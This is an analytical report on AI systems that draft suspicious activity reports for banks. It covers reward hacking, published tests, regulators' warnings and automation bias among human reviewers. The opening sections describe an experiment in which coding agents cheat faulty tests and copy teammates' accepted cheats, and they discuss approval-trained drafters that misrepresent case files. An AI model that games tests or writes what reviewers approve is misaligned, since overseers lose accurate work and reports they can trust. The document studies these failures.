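Models can also pick up bad practices without further training, by reading what other models got away with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with AI agents that wrote code. Each problem came with visible tests, including a faulty one that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass particular tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

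Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In other experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each entry labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents didn't always need an example to cheat. Vaid told some agents, working alone with no record to copy from, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 out of 68 cheated. Among agents who had an empty record and were not told this, 4 out of 68 cheated.

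Marking a cheat as rejected reduced copying but didn't stop it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, the share of agents copying it fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and caught 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat still copied it. Vaid suggests that the record gives agents both permission to cheat and a working method, and that rejecting the cheat removes the permission but leaves the method visible.

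A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record.

A bank could create similar conditions by showing its drafter a library of approved SARs as examples. One of them might say that a review of related accounts found no connections, when the software had actually failed and no review took place. That example would give the drafter a sentence that passed review and suggest that the bank accepts it. If an auditor later catches the error, adding a note to the example may help less than deleting it, though Vaid didn't test deletion.

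The comparison is limited because Vaid's problems were impossible to pass honestly, whereas most honest narratives will get through quality control, so a drafter has less to gain by copying a bad one. The habit of cheating also didn't always carry over to the next problem. An agent that moved straight on to another problem cheated 70% of the time if it had seen an accepted cheat on the first, and 32% of the time if it hadn't. A fresh agent given only the earlier agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheat spread widely on the first problem, but no agent cheated on the next.

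All five OpenAI models that Vaid tested were more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one. A bank may therefore be able to avoid much of this problem by testing models for cheating before it chooses one, rather than only comparing their approval rates.

### How closely the tasks resemble SAR drafting

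The reading task is the closest to writing a SAR because the passage corresponds to the case file. A reviewer could in principle discover that an argument misrepresents the passage, just as a compliance officer could discover that nobody compared the login devices. The experiments therefore bear on whether training makes a narrative less faithful to the file, but not on whether it makes the narrative a worse guide to guilt.

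Every experiment also had a standard for correct answers, which a bank lacks. Several people with no time limit had established the right answers to the reading questions, and the programming problems had full sets of tests. Without those, Wen and colleagues would have seen approvals rise and could have concluded that the model had improved. A bank that trains a drafting model on approvals would see the same rise and might draw the same conclusion, because investigators seldom report back to the bank.

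Mahmoud and colleagues show that the training score might give a developer little warning. Under the weak grader, it was at or near its highest when training ended, even though the panel's score had peaked much earlier. They did find a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They compared how likely the model was to write the same answer with and without the checklist, and this measure levelled off or reversed at about the time real progress stopped. But it only detects when a model has stopped learning the checklist. If the checklist doesn't describe a useful SAR, a drafter can learn it completely and still miss the funnel account.

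The results apply most directly to a vendor that trains a model to win approvals. A bank that tries twenty prompts and keeps the most successful is optimizing against the grader far less than a training run does, so it should expect a smaller distortion. A bank that only writes instructions gets whatever habits the model already has, plus any the model picks up from approved examples.

SAR drafting could be safer or more dangerous than these tasks. Compliance officers know more about laundering than Wen and colleagues' freelancers knew about their passages, and they have more to lose by approving a false statement. Current drafters are also much more capable than the small models in the reading experiment, so they should make fewer mistakes. But a case file can be far longer than 5,000 tokens and may be spread across several systems.

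A drafter also needs an acceptable way to report that it couldn't find an answer. The model in the reading task had to choose A or B even when the code had cut off the part of the passage with the answer, so it could only guess and argue for its guess. Vaid's agents could stop and report the problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so every time. If a bank treats "the device comparison failed" as a defect in a draft, its drafter loses that option, and reviewers' approvals will favour whatever it writes instead.

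## AI drafters in banks: published tests and regulators' reports

The published tests of AI drafters measure how complete, accurate or convenient people find the drafts, but none measures whether a drafted report helped catch a criminal.

The published tests also don't cover training a model to write what reviewers approve. The developers describe giving existing language models instructions, examples and feedback, and none reports training a model this way.

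*AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025), an overview of the field, says that early tools analysed investigators' notes and past SARs, which helped standardise wording. Newer tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model before the model writes. The overview describes consistency with regulators' expectations as a benefit. It does benefit the bank, but standard wording can make cases harder for investigators to tell apart.

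### How Co-Investigator AI checks its drafts

Naik and colleagues first tried giving raw case data to general-purpose models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, and asking for a narrative. They built Co-Investigator AI after this approach failed. The models did reasonably well on simple cases, but on cases with several suspects, overlapping crimes and long transaction histories, they invented interactions and transactions, even when told not to add anything. Correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved. The researchers give no error counts. GPT-4 and Claude 3 are several generations old, so current models would probably do much better.

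To solve this, they divided the work among specialised agents. Seven of the agents look for particular warning signs, such as unusual locations or payment disputes, and can use a tool that searches for hidden links between accounts. In Calder's case, this tool might find the three other customers who pay Northgate, if its data includes their payments or login devices.

The compliance agent then makes four kinds of check on the draft:

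- A language model judges whether the text is coherent.
- Fixed rules compare the draft with the specialised agents' findings and flag anything that is missing or doesn't match.
- The agent compares amounts, dates, places and identities with the original alert data.
- It confirms that the draft includes everything regulators require.

This is much better than a grader that sees only the finished text, like the graders in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. It should catch an invented deposit, and it should flag a narrative that leaves out Northgate's other payers if the account-linking tool had found them.

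The compliance agent also compares each draft with narratives that the company has already approved, to keep their structure and quality consistent. If most of those resemble the structuring narrative about Calder, this comparison could make the funnel-account narrative look like a mistake, even if its substance is sound. It could also spread bad habits, as the shared record did among Vaid's coding agents. The system's memory stores "investigative outcomes", which would help correct these problems in the rare cases where the bank learns what the police found.

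The system uses investigators' edits to improve later drafts. Naik and colleagues compare this to Self-Refine, a method in which a model improves its work through repeated feedback without further training. They also mention "adaptive updates to agent models" but don't explain what these involve. The editing tool collects the data a developer would need to train a drafter on investigators' approval, so a later version could easily be trained that way.

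### Six investigators' ratings

Before releasing the system, Naik and colleagues compared its drafts with narratives that human investigators had written for the same kinds of case. Part of the score depended on whether the introduction had the right dates, amounts and suspects. For the rest, they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how close the draft was in meaning to the investigator's version on seven aspects of compliance. The researchers say the scores were consistently high, including for cases of financial exploitation of elderly people, but they don't publish them.

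Scoring a draft by its similarity to an expert's narrative makes sense if the expert understood the case. If an investigator had described Calder as a structuring suspect, a draft that correctly described the funnel account would score lower.

Six investigators from a financial technology company then rated the system from 1 to 5, giving it 3.52 for the completeness of its narratives and 3.06 for efficiency gains. Naik and colleagues divide these ratings by five and conclude that the drafts are 70% complete and save investigators around 61%. Neither conclusion follows, because 3.06 is barely above the middle of the scale and even the lowest possible rating would come out as 20%. The researchers don't report how long the work took or how many drafts the investigators read.

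The investigators' rating for spotting unusual locations was 5.00, which the paper describes as "perfect accuracy". The rating shows that they were impressed, but measuring the agent's accuracy would require comparing its findings with known answers. The published ratings also omit the account-linking tool, the part most likely to expose a case like Calder's.

The ratings do at least seem honest. A drafter that had mastered the art of pleasing reviewers would presumably have scored better than this.

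### Written explanations at a Singapore bank

The Singapore bank OCBC has published a more informative test. A money mule is someone whose bank account passes on the proceeds of fraud. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe a system that looks for such accounts in three steps:

1. A classifier estimates from 280 features how likely each customer is to be a mule.
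2. A method called SHAP calculates how much each feature raised or lowered the customer's score.
3. A language model receives the ten most influential features and writes an explanation for the analyst who will review the alert.

Much like an AI drafter, the model has to turn data into an account of why someone looks suspicious, though its explanation isn't a SAR narrative. Its instructions limit it to citing the ten features and forbid speculation.

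Analysts said the written explanations made reviewing alerts less tiring and let them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. An earlier version of the system had shown them charts of the features' contributions, which took time to interpret. The explanations also drew their attention to non-transaction warning signs that they didn't usually monitor. When alerts involved little money but worrying behaviour, analysts suggested watching the accounts for a few weeks instead of dismissing the alerts, which could prevent missed cases.

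The study didn't test whether the explanations made analysts more accurate. To find out, the bank would have to compare analysts' verdicts on the same cases with and without the explanations. Analysts' approval isn't enough to show better accuracy, because people can find a wrong explanation convincing. The same limit applies to earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues, in which over 90% of non-experts found such explanations convincing.

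Evaluators who didn't know which model had written each explanation scored three models' explanations of 20 alerts from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and readiness for use. Completeness meant covering the warning signs an analyst would expect, and readiness for use meant an analyst could paste the text into a write-up.

| Model | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Readiness for use |
|---|---|---|---|
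| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.20 | 2.90 | 3.35 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.65 | 3.30 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.55 | 2.80 | 2.60 |

The most common mistakes were exaggerating a feature's contribution, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misunderstanding the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. The bank chose GPT-OSS because it was the most accurate and the fastest, although Qwen covered more of the warning signs.

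All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test doesn't show what the models would write about an innocent customer. The instructions call for red flags that explain the customer's score, but not for innocent explanations. Like FlowShield, the cryptocurrency system, this system will make a false alarm look as suspicious as possible.

One of the two sample explanations in the paper seems to contain a mistake. It states that the customer has five open accounts, opened the latest one recently, and "has been around" for over 32 years, which could indicate "an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes". The classifier's three most influential features are the number of open accounts, the days since the latest opening and the days since the customer's birth. The 32 years are therefore probably the customer's age, which the model seems to have treated as the length of the customer's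 relationship with the bank. An analyst confirmed that the customer was a mule, which may well have been right, but this confirmation wouldn't have revealed the mistake in the explanation.

### Better detection, mostly from the classifier

OCBC's results are also the best published evidence that AI has improved detection in a bank. Under the old system of fixed rules, analysts confirmed 61% of 211 alerts a month as mules. With the new system, they confirmed 89% of 302. That works out at about 129 confirmed mules a month before and 269 afterwards. (Zhang and colleagues also report that the system found 60% more than "existing review workflows" did, but they don't show how they calculated this.)

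The classifier selected the customers, so the result is mostly due to it rather than the language model. The explanations may have helped indirectly, since Zhang and colleagues say that good predictions alone weren't enough to get analysts to use the system. Under Takáts's model, this kind of improvement is better than making reports cheaper to write.

The results come from one month at one bank with three analysts, and the figures aren't fully consistent. Elsewhere in the paper, analysts review 100 cases a week, which would be about 400 in four weeks, not 302. The analysts who confirmed the alerts had also just read an explanation of why each customer looked like a mule. Persuasion could explain some of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain most of it because the analysts still had to examine the accounts.

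The analysts' verdicts are then used to retrain the classifier. If a persuasive explanation leads an analyst to confirm an innocent customer as suspicious, the classifier will be trained to flag similar customers. This is the closest any of these systems comes to training on approval, though it affects which customers get flagged, not how the language model writes.

Nobody knows how many money mules the system misses. It caught 82% of them in tests on past cases, but those tests included only customers whose cases someone had already reviewed. A test of *KONTOGRAPH*, the payment-screening system, gives some idea of how misleading it can be to rely on reviewed cases. Its developer, Ahmed Abolfadl, ran it on about 1.56 million simulated payments, of which 2,995 were criminal. To imitate a bank's records, the simulation marked a crime as confirmed only if an old rule-based system flagged the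 payment and an investigator agreed. This process confirmed only 14.5% of the criminal payments, and it confirmed those designed to avoid detection about half as often as ordinary criminal ones.

The 14.5% depends on how Abolfadl designed the simulation, so it isn't an estimate for real banks. But any bank that tests a classifier or a drafter on its own past cases will leave out the crimes it missed, and it can't count them.

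FinTech Global's *AI is reshaping AML in Australia* reports a larger improvement at Australia Post, which offers banking services. A new anti-money-laundering system there more than halved false alarms and increased detection of suspicious activity by 135%. The resulting intelligence also helped to break up a laundering syndicate, which is impressive because it is a result from an actual investigation. However, the example comes from Napier AI, which sells such software, and it isn't evidence that AI-written narratives help, because it concerns a whole new monitoring system.

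### KONTOGRAPH's missing payments

KONTOGRAPH's reference to "0 related payment(s)" came from a sensible attempt to give investigators something they could check. KONTOGRAPH explains an alert by describing a change that would have prevented it, such as removing two particular payments, rather than by listing influential features. An investigator can look up those payments.

Explanations based on an overall indicator do not point to any payment, but the shared template cited payments anyway. Abolfadl's new wording for these explanations includes a warning that the indicator "does not on its own identify conduct to report". From this warning, the reviewer can see that someone still needs to find the suspicious payments or close the case. It also makes the draft look weaker, and a reviewer might well prefer a version without it.

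Abolfadl describes this failure as characteristic of automated report writing. The invented transactions in Naik and colleagues' paper and the inflated values at OCBC support this. KONTOGRAPH is a prototype that has never handled a real payment, so the zero shows how such an error can happen but not how often.

Another of Abolfadl's tests shows how average scores can hide such errors. Converting the classifier to a portable file format changed its average score by less than one ten-millionth, but reversed 774 of 303,129 decisions and increased the number of alerts by 12%, because many payments were very close to the alert threshold. OCBC's average accuracy rating of 4.20 could likewise hide a few explanations with tenfold errors that could mislead an investigator.

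### What the tests measured

| What was tested | Completeness | Factual accuracy | Time saved | Crime detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Investigator AI's drafts (Naik and colleagues) | Investigators' ratings | Investigators' ratings | Investigators' ratings, no timings | No |
| OCBC's explanations (Zhang and colleagues) | Ratings on 20 alerts | Ratings on 20 alerts | Analysts' comments | No |
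| OCBC's classifier (Zhang and colleagues) | n/a | n/a | n/a | Yes, judged by analysts |
| *KONTOGRAPH*'s text | No | One error, found and corrected | No | No |
| *KONTOGRAPH*'s classifier | n/a | n/a | n/a | Yes, in simulated payments |

Researchers have measured detection only for the software that selects cases, because its output is a list of customers or payments that they can compare with known crimes. A drafted narrative affects detection only through the person who reads it, so testing one requires readers, time and cases with known answers.

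Tests of other AI systems avoid this difficulty by requiring an answer instead of a narrative. *AMLBench* (2026) gives an AI agent a few clues about a real laundering incident on a blockchain, a public record of cryptocurrency transactions. The agent uses the results of each search to decide what to look up next, then submits the transfers it considers relevant. An agent that submits the wrong transfers fails, even if it writes well.

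*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tests language models on deciding whether to close an alert. Banks compare customers' names with official sanctions lists, and the software often flags someone who merely has a similar name. The model has to decide whether there is clear evidence that the customer is not the listed person. Wrongly clearing a sanctioned person lets them use the bank, which is much worse than wasting some of an investigator's time on an innocent customer, but an average approval rating would not distinguish between the two mistakes.

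Some systems are designed to make the written reasons easier to test. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, require the model to cite its evidence and list contradicting or missing evidence separately. They then change the facts slightly to see whether the recommendation and reasons change sensibly.

### AUSTRAC's warning to banks

Regulators see reports from many banks, so they might notice a decline in quality that no single bank would. In December 2025 AUSTRAC warned banks about relying too heavily on AI to write SARs. The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it*, which summarises a report in The Australian, says AUSTRAC officials met several banks to urge more careful use of AI. They reportedly reprimanded one major bank in private.

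Katie Miller, AUSTRAC's deputy chief executive, said the agency didn't want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports full of data but with little intelligence value. She also warned that banks might be filing defensively, submitting large numbers of reports simply to avoid penalties.

The warning is good evidence that the regulator is worried, but weaker evidence that AI has already made reports worse. Miller said that banks seemed to be leaning towards fewer, better reports, and that AUSTRAC would need to assess any use of AI "just to increase the volume". The account of the private meetings comes from unnamed industry sources, and the article gives no figures for how many reports AI wrote or how many of those were poor. AUSTRAC's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) records a 19% rise in SARs received in the year to June 2025, but the total doesn't separate AI-written reports from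 others.

AUSTRAC has since repeated its concern about low-value reports. In *Cost to small business* (2026), a February briefing released under freedom of information law in November, AUSTRAC offered the government, among other things, a reduction in reports that "contribute little to overall intelligence outcomes". It presents this as part of a programme to reduce the burden of regulation.

AUSTRAC has also criticised firms for reporting too little. In April 2026 its chief executive, Brendan Thomas, told foreign banks that "Low reporting doesn't mean low risk", according to IT Brief Australia. Their 50 Australian branches had moved A$2.5 trillion in and out of the country in a year. The agency raised similar concerns about the wealth managers that filed nothing.

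These messages are compatible because they address different firms. But a compliance officer who isn't sure which group the bank is in will probably worry more about filing too little, because a missed case can end in a public penalty, while AUSTRAC's complaint about low-quality reports led at most to a private reprimand.

In its updated guide to writing SARs, AUSTRAC asks for simple language, logical headings and ordinary capitalisation. Text entirely in capitals is harder for analysts to read and interferes with software that picks out the names of people and businesses. AUSTRAC uses language models to analyse SARs, so AI may now process an AI-drafted report before a person reads it.

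An AI drafter can easily follow these rules, and they serve a purpose. For example, if Calder's narrative names Northgate Handsets in ordinary type, software is more likely to link the narrative to other reports about the company.

### A forecast of more reports, not better ones

Jim Richards, who once ran anti-money-laundering compliance at Wells Fargo, told Butler in April 2026 that AI agents could be "a game changer" but would guarantee more SARs, "not necessarily better and fewer" ones.

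Butler expects filings to surge over the next two to four years, as the largest banks adopt systems in which several AI agents take a case from screening to the finished document, and others copy them. A small team that handles a few cases a week might then handle dozens.

Richards's reasoning is based on incentives, not on any weakness in the technology. "You're not going to get in trouble from filing too much," Richards said, adding that nobody ever had. That may be true in the United States, but BaFin's 2025 penalty shows it isn't true everywhere. Butler summarises the usual policy as "when in doubt, file" and argues that it shouldn't change.

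This is good advice for a single American bank, because filing a weak SAR costs it little and failing to file a good one can cost it a great deal. But it is harder to defend for the banks as a group, since Butler also warns that a flood of AI-written reports would make investigators' work harder. Takáts proposed a fee per report for much the same reason.

The surge hadn't come in 2025, which Butler describes as a steady year. If it does, it will probably appear first at the few very large firms that file most American SARs.

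Richards also asks whether the existing reports are useful: "Has anybody asked law enforcement?" Butler gives the example of cannabis, which many American states allow but federal law has restricted. Since 2014 banks have filed SARs on cannabis businesses under special guidance from FinCEN. After twelve years, there is still no clear public account of whether those reports have led to anything.

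## How carefully people check machine-written work

In almost every AI drafting system that banks and researchers have described, a person reviews each report before it goes to the authorities. The reviewer should catch an invented transaction, a false statement about related accounts or, ideally, a narrative about the wrong crime. Careful review makes the system's recurring errors matter much less, but in a rubber-stamp review, the reviewer signs off without checking enough to notice them, and the signature makes the report look more reliable than it is.

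None of the published bank tests measured how many errors reviewers caught. The best evidence comes from other fields, mainly medicine, where researchers know the right answer and can count how often a professional accepts a wrong one.

### Four reasons to approve a wrong draft

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research by an international group of experts, attributes the bias to missed warning signs, a belief that the machine knows better and a preference for mental shortcuts.

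A compliance officer reviewing the draft about Calder could approve a mistake for any of these reasons:

- Trust in the machine: the officer assumes that the drafter searches accounts better than a person would, so "no connections found" settles the matter.
- Lack of time: the officer has doubts, but also has 30 more drafts to finish today.
- Rarity of errors: the last 200 drafts were sound, so checking this one seems pointless.
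- No penalty for approving: a wrong draft will probably never come back, but a late one will.

Each cause of careless checking needs a different remedy. A course on the weaknesses of AI might reduce trust in the drafts, but it won't help an officer who has four minutes per draft. The rarity of errors is the hardest cause to remove, because skimming is partly a sensible response to it. If a full check against the case file takes half an hour, an officer finds an error every hour on average when half of all drafts are wrong, but only every 25 hours when 2% are.

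In most of the experiments below, between an eighth and just over half of the machine's suggestions were wrong. Reviewers of a good AI drafter would see errors much less often, so the experiments may overstate how carefully those reviewers would check.

### Doctors who had the right answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 doctors working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each one, the doctor saw a language model's answer with the textbook or guideline passages it cited, judged whether those passages supported the answer, and could then change their own answer. The model's errors were real, not planted by the researchers, and it was wrong one time in eight on the questions that three doctors rated.

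The model helped the doctors on average. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. But a reviewer's main job is to reject the model's answers when they are wrong, and how well the doctors did that depended on the citations.

| Doctor's view of the citations | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice |
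|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the model's answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| None supports it | 23 of 25 (92%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

These doctors read the evidence and followed it, as careful reviewers should, but it sometimes misled them. However, the numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign convincing and unconvincing citations at random. Wrong answers with a plausible source may have come from harder questions, on which the doctors were already less sure.

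A SAR narrative that gives a date and transaction number for every claim will look well supported too. The structuring narrative about Calder would pass a citation check because every deposit in it is real. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a related problem with an AI agent that could overrule a fraud classifier. The agent's coherent written reasons were "a source of misplaced confidence" rather than a sign of better judgement.

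In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically still scored lower on diagnosis when some of that output was wrong. The 44 doctors had received this training as part of a 20-hour course. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Both groups saw the same advice on the other three cases, so the gap on the altered ones was probably about twice as large.

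That trial compares bad advice with good advice, so the harm it found is unsurprising and doesn't show that the doctors did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice did push accuracy below its unaided level.

Experience helps people check a machine's work, but less than a bank might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

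| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestion here was only a category on a scale, with no persuasive text. According to the same review, it is plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias worse, but the review found no study that had tested this directly. The judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong answers after a model was trained, but the training had changed both the style of the answers and the evidence the model invented.

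### Harm per decision and harm per error

Two studies of pathologists seem more reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts with AI advice estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Their estimates moved from the right side of a clinical threshold to the wrong side in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). In the randomised trial *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations.

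Both percentages count harm as a share of all decisions, including those in which the AI was right and could do no harm. When the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study had been right and the model was wrong, they gave up their answer 35% of the time. But they changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 3% of all decisions, so they also look safe when harm is measured this way.

A bank that reports on its own reviewers can show a low rate of mistaken approvals even if they catch no errors. If 1% of drafts are wrong and reviewers approve every draft without reading it, the bank can truthfully report that only 1% of its approvals were mistaken. But the false approval rate, the share of wrong drafts that reviewers accept, would be 100%.

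In the lung study, pathologists were still more accurate with AI than without it, and gains were far more common than losses. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, however, the AI corrected 29 threshold errors and caused 38, so by that measure the experts would have done slightly better without it.

### Which mistakes people catch

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment that shows which kinds of error people miss. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker had to decide whether the statement was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves, without AI, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made in earlier work.

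Each worker checked ten tables, and the researchers measured performance on the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure. Workers caught 82% of the errors that changed a digit and about 77% of those that used a real figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the rules about which emissions to count. In another case, the figure was right but workers needed to know those rules to see why, and only 21% accepted it.

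A reviewer of Calder's narrative could face the same range of mistakes. A wrong total for the deposits is like a changed digit, and a deposit listed under the wrong branch is like a figure from the wrong cell. Calling the activity structuring when the evidence points to a funnel account is closer to breaking a rule, because every number can be right while the conclusion is wrong. Compliance officers know their rules far better than the workers in Beck and colleagues' study knew emissions accounting, so they should catch more than 31% of such mistakes, but they probably wouldn't find them as easily as a wrong total.

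Omissions may be harder still to catch. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, found that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a missing sentence doesn't make the text look odd, as a misheard word often does. The review warns that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. The worst fault in the structuring narrative is that it leaves out Northgate and the three other accounts.

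Review also worked well in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of AMIE, Google's medical language model. General cardiologists reported clinically significant inventions in 6.5% of its responses, but they usually identified these when they oversaw the model, and the combination made fewer errors overall. Many of the inventions were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex or mentioning a feature that wasn't in the heart scan report. A cardiologist can check a claim like that by looking at the report. A compliance officer can check a deposit just as quickly, but to check that nobody else pays Northgate, they have to repeat a search across the bank's other customers.

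### Time, pay and explanations

The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* followed bad advice over the threshold in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but their errors were larger under pressure. The comparison is only descriptive because too few cases remained for a proper statistical test. Among Beck and colleagues' workers, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although slower workers did better once the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes. Neither study reproduces the conditions at a bank with a backlog of hundreds of cases and a 30-day deadline.

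People also reject less when rejecting takes more effort. Beck and colleagues made half their workers type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites only the drop in corrections, which makes the extra effort sound more harmful than it was. The two effects could be less balanced in a bank. If most drafts are sound, requiring a written reason for every rejection will prevent many needless rejections but also let through some of the few drafts that deserved one.

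A bonus for accuracy made no difference in the same experiment. It was only £0.75 and went to the top tenth of workers, so it was a weak test of whether incentives matter. A comparison of earlier studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that incentives do matter. Nine studies found automation bias and four didn't. All four used experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies with a similar design that did find a bias found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the other studies paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake.

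That is the best reason to expect compliance officers to do better than these averages. But although they have expertise, as doctors do, they seldom learn what happened to a SAR, whereas a doctor may see the patient again and so usually sees the consequences of a decision.

In Beck and colleagues' study, workers' personal attitudes predicted their performance better than pay did. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a bank could improve its reviewers by making them sceptical.

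*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of a machine's advice don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more to a machine as its output gets harder to check. A ten-page narrative with an explanation for every step could therefore get less scrutiny than a short one.

Warnings aimed at particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three models from other families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.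 Because they saw both cues, the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

A bank could have other models rate each narrative in the same way and have the officer check the doubtful ones first. But the models would need the whole case file. If they saw only the summary the drafter received, they could all approve a narrative that omits Northgate.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

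If people often miss a machine's mistakes, requiring a person to approve its work could itself do harm. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. The policies depend on people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, which Green argues they are mostly unable to do. Green also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt an algorithm it couldn't otherwise defend by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that human takes the blame instead of the vendor or the managers who chose the system.

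The argument fits banks well. Few banks would tell an examiner that a language model files SARs on its own, but many could say that an officer approves every draft. If the draft about Calder falsely states that a review found no related accounts, the officer who signed it will have to explain the error, even though someone else bought the drafting software and set the daily quota of drafts.

The best reply is that Green's evidence counts against badly designed oversight, and that better designs are possible. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that an organisation needs ways to evaluate whether its oversight works, and that it can spread the job over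 several people and levels.

Green concedes that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse to look into, overrode many of a risk tool's mistaken scores. Green also accepts that people can do better if they decide before seeing the machine's advice. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study worked in that order, and their accuracy rose by almost 12 points.

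The reply shows that good oversight is possible, but it doesn't justify a policy that requires only a signature. The officer reviewing Calder's narrative can send it back, but has the relevant knowledge only if the case file is open and shows which searches ran and which failed. Self-control is hard at the end of a long queue, and an officer whose manager counts cleared drafts has a reason to clear this one. To decide first, the officer would have to read the file before the narrative, which would use up much of the time the drafter saves.

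Green and these critics both want evidence that oversight works. Green wants an agency to provide that evidence for its own form of oversight, and to win public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. Their remaining dispute is mostly over who has to produce the evidence and when. For SARs it makes sense to put that burden on the bank, since outsiders seldom see the case file and can't tell a careful approval from a careless one.

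### Cigna's bulk denials

Records from working systems show how people check cases over months and under real targets, while experiments give people a few cases for an hour or so. For example, in 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, a large American health insurer. The documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

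Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, PXDX, compared each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which the company would pay, and flagged the mismatches. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," said one, who added that 50 claims took ten seconds. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

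Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. It didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. Patients later sued in California. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna said it used the technology to verify the coding of standard, low-cost procedures, and called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

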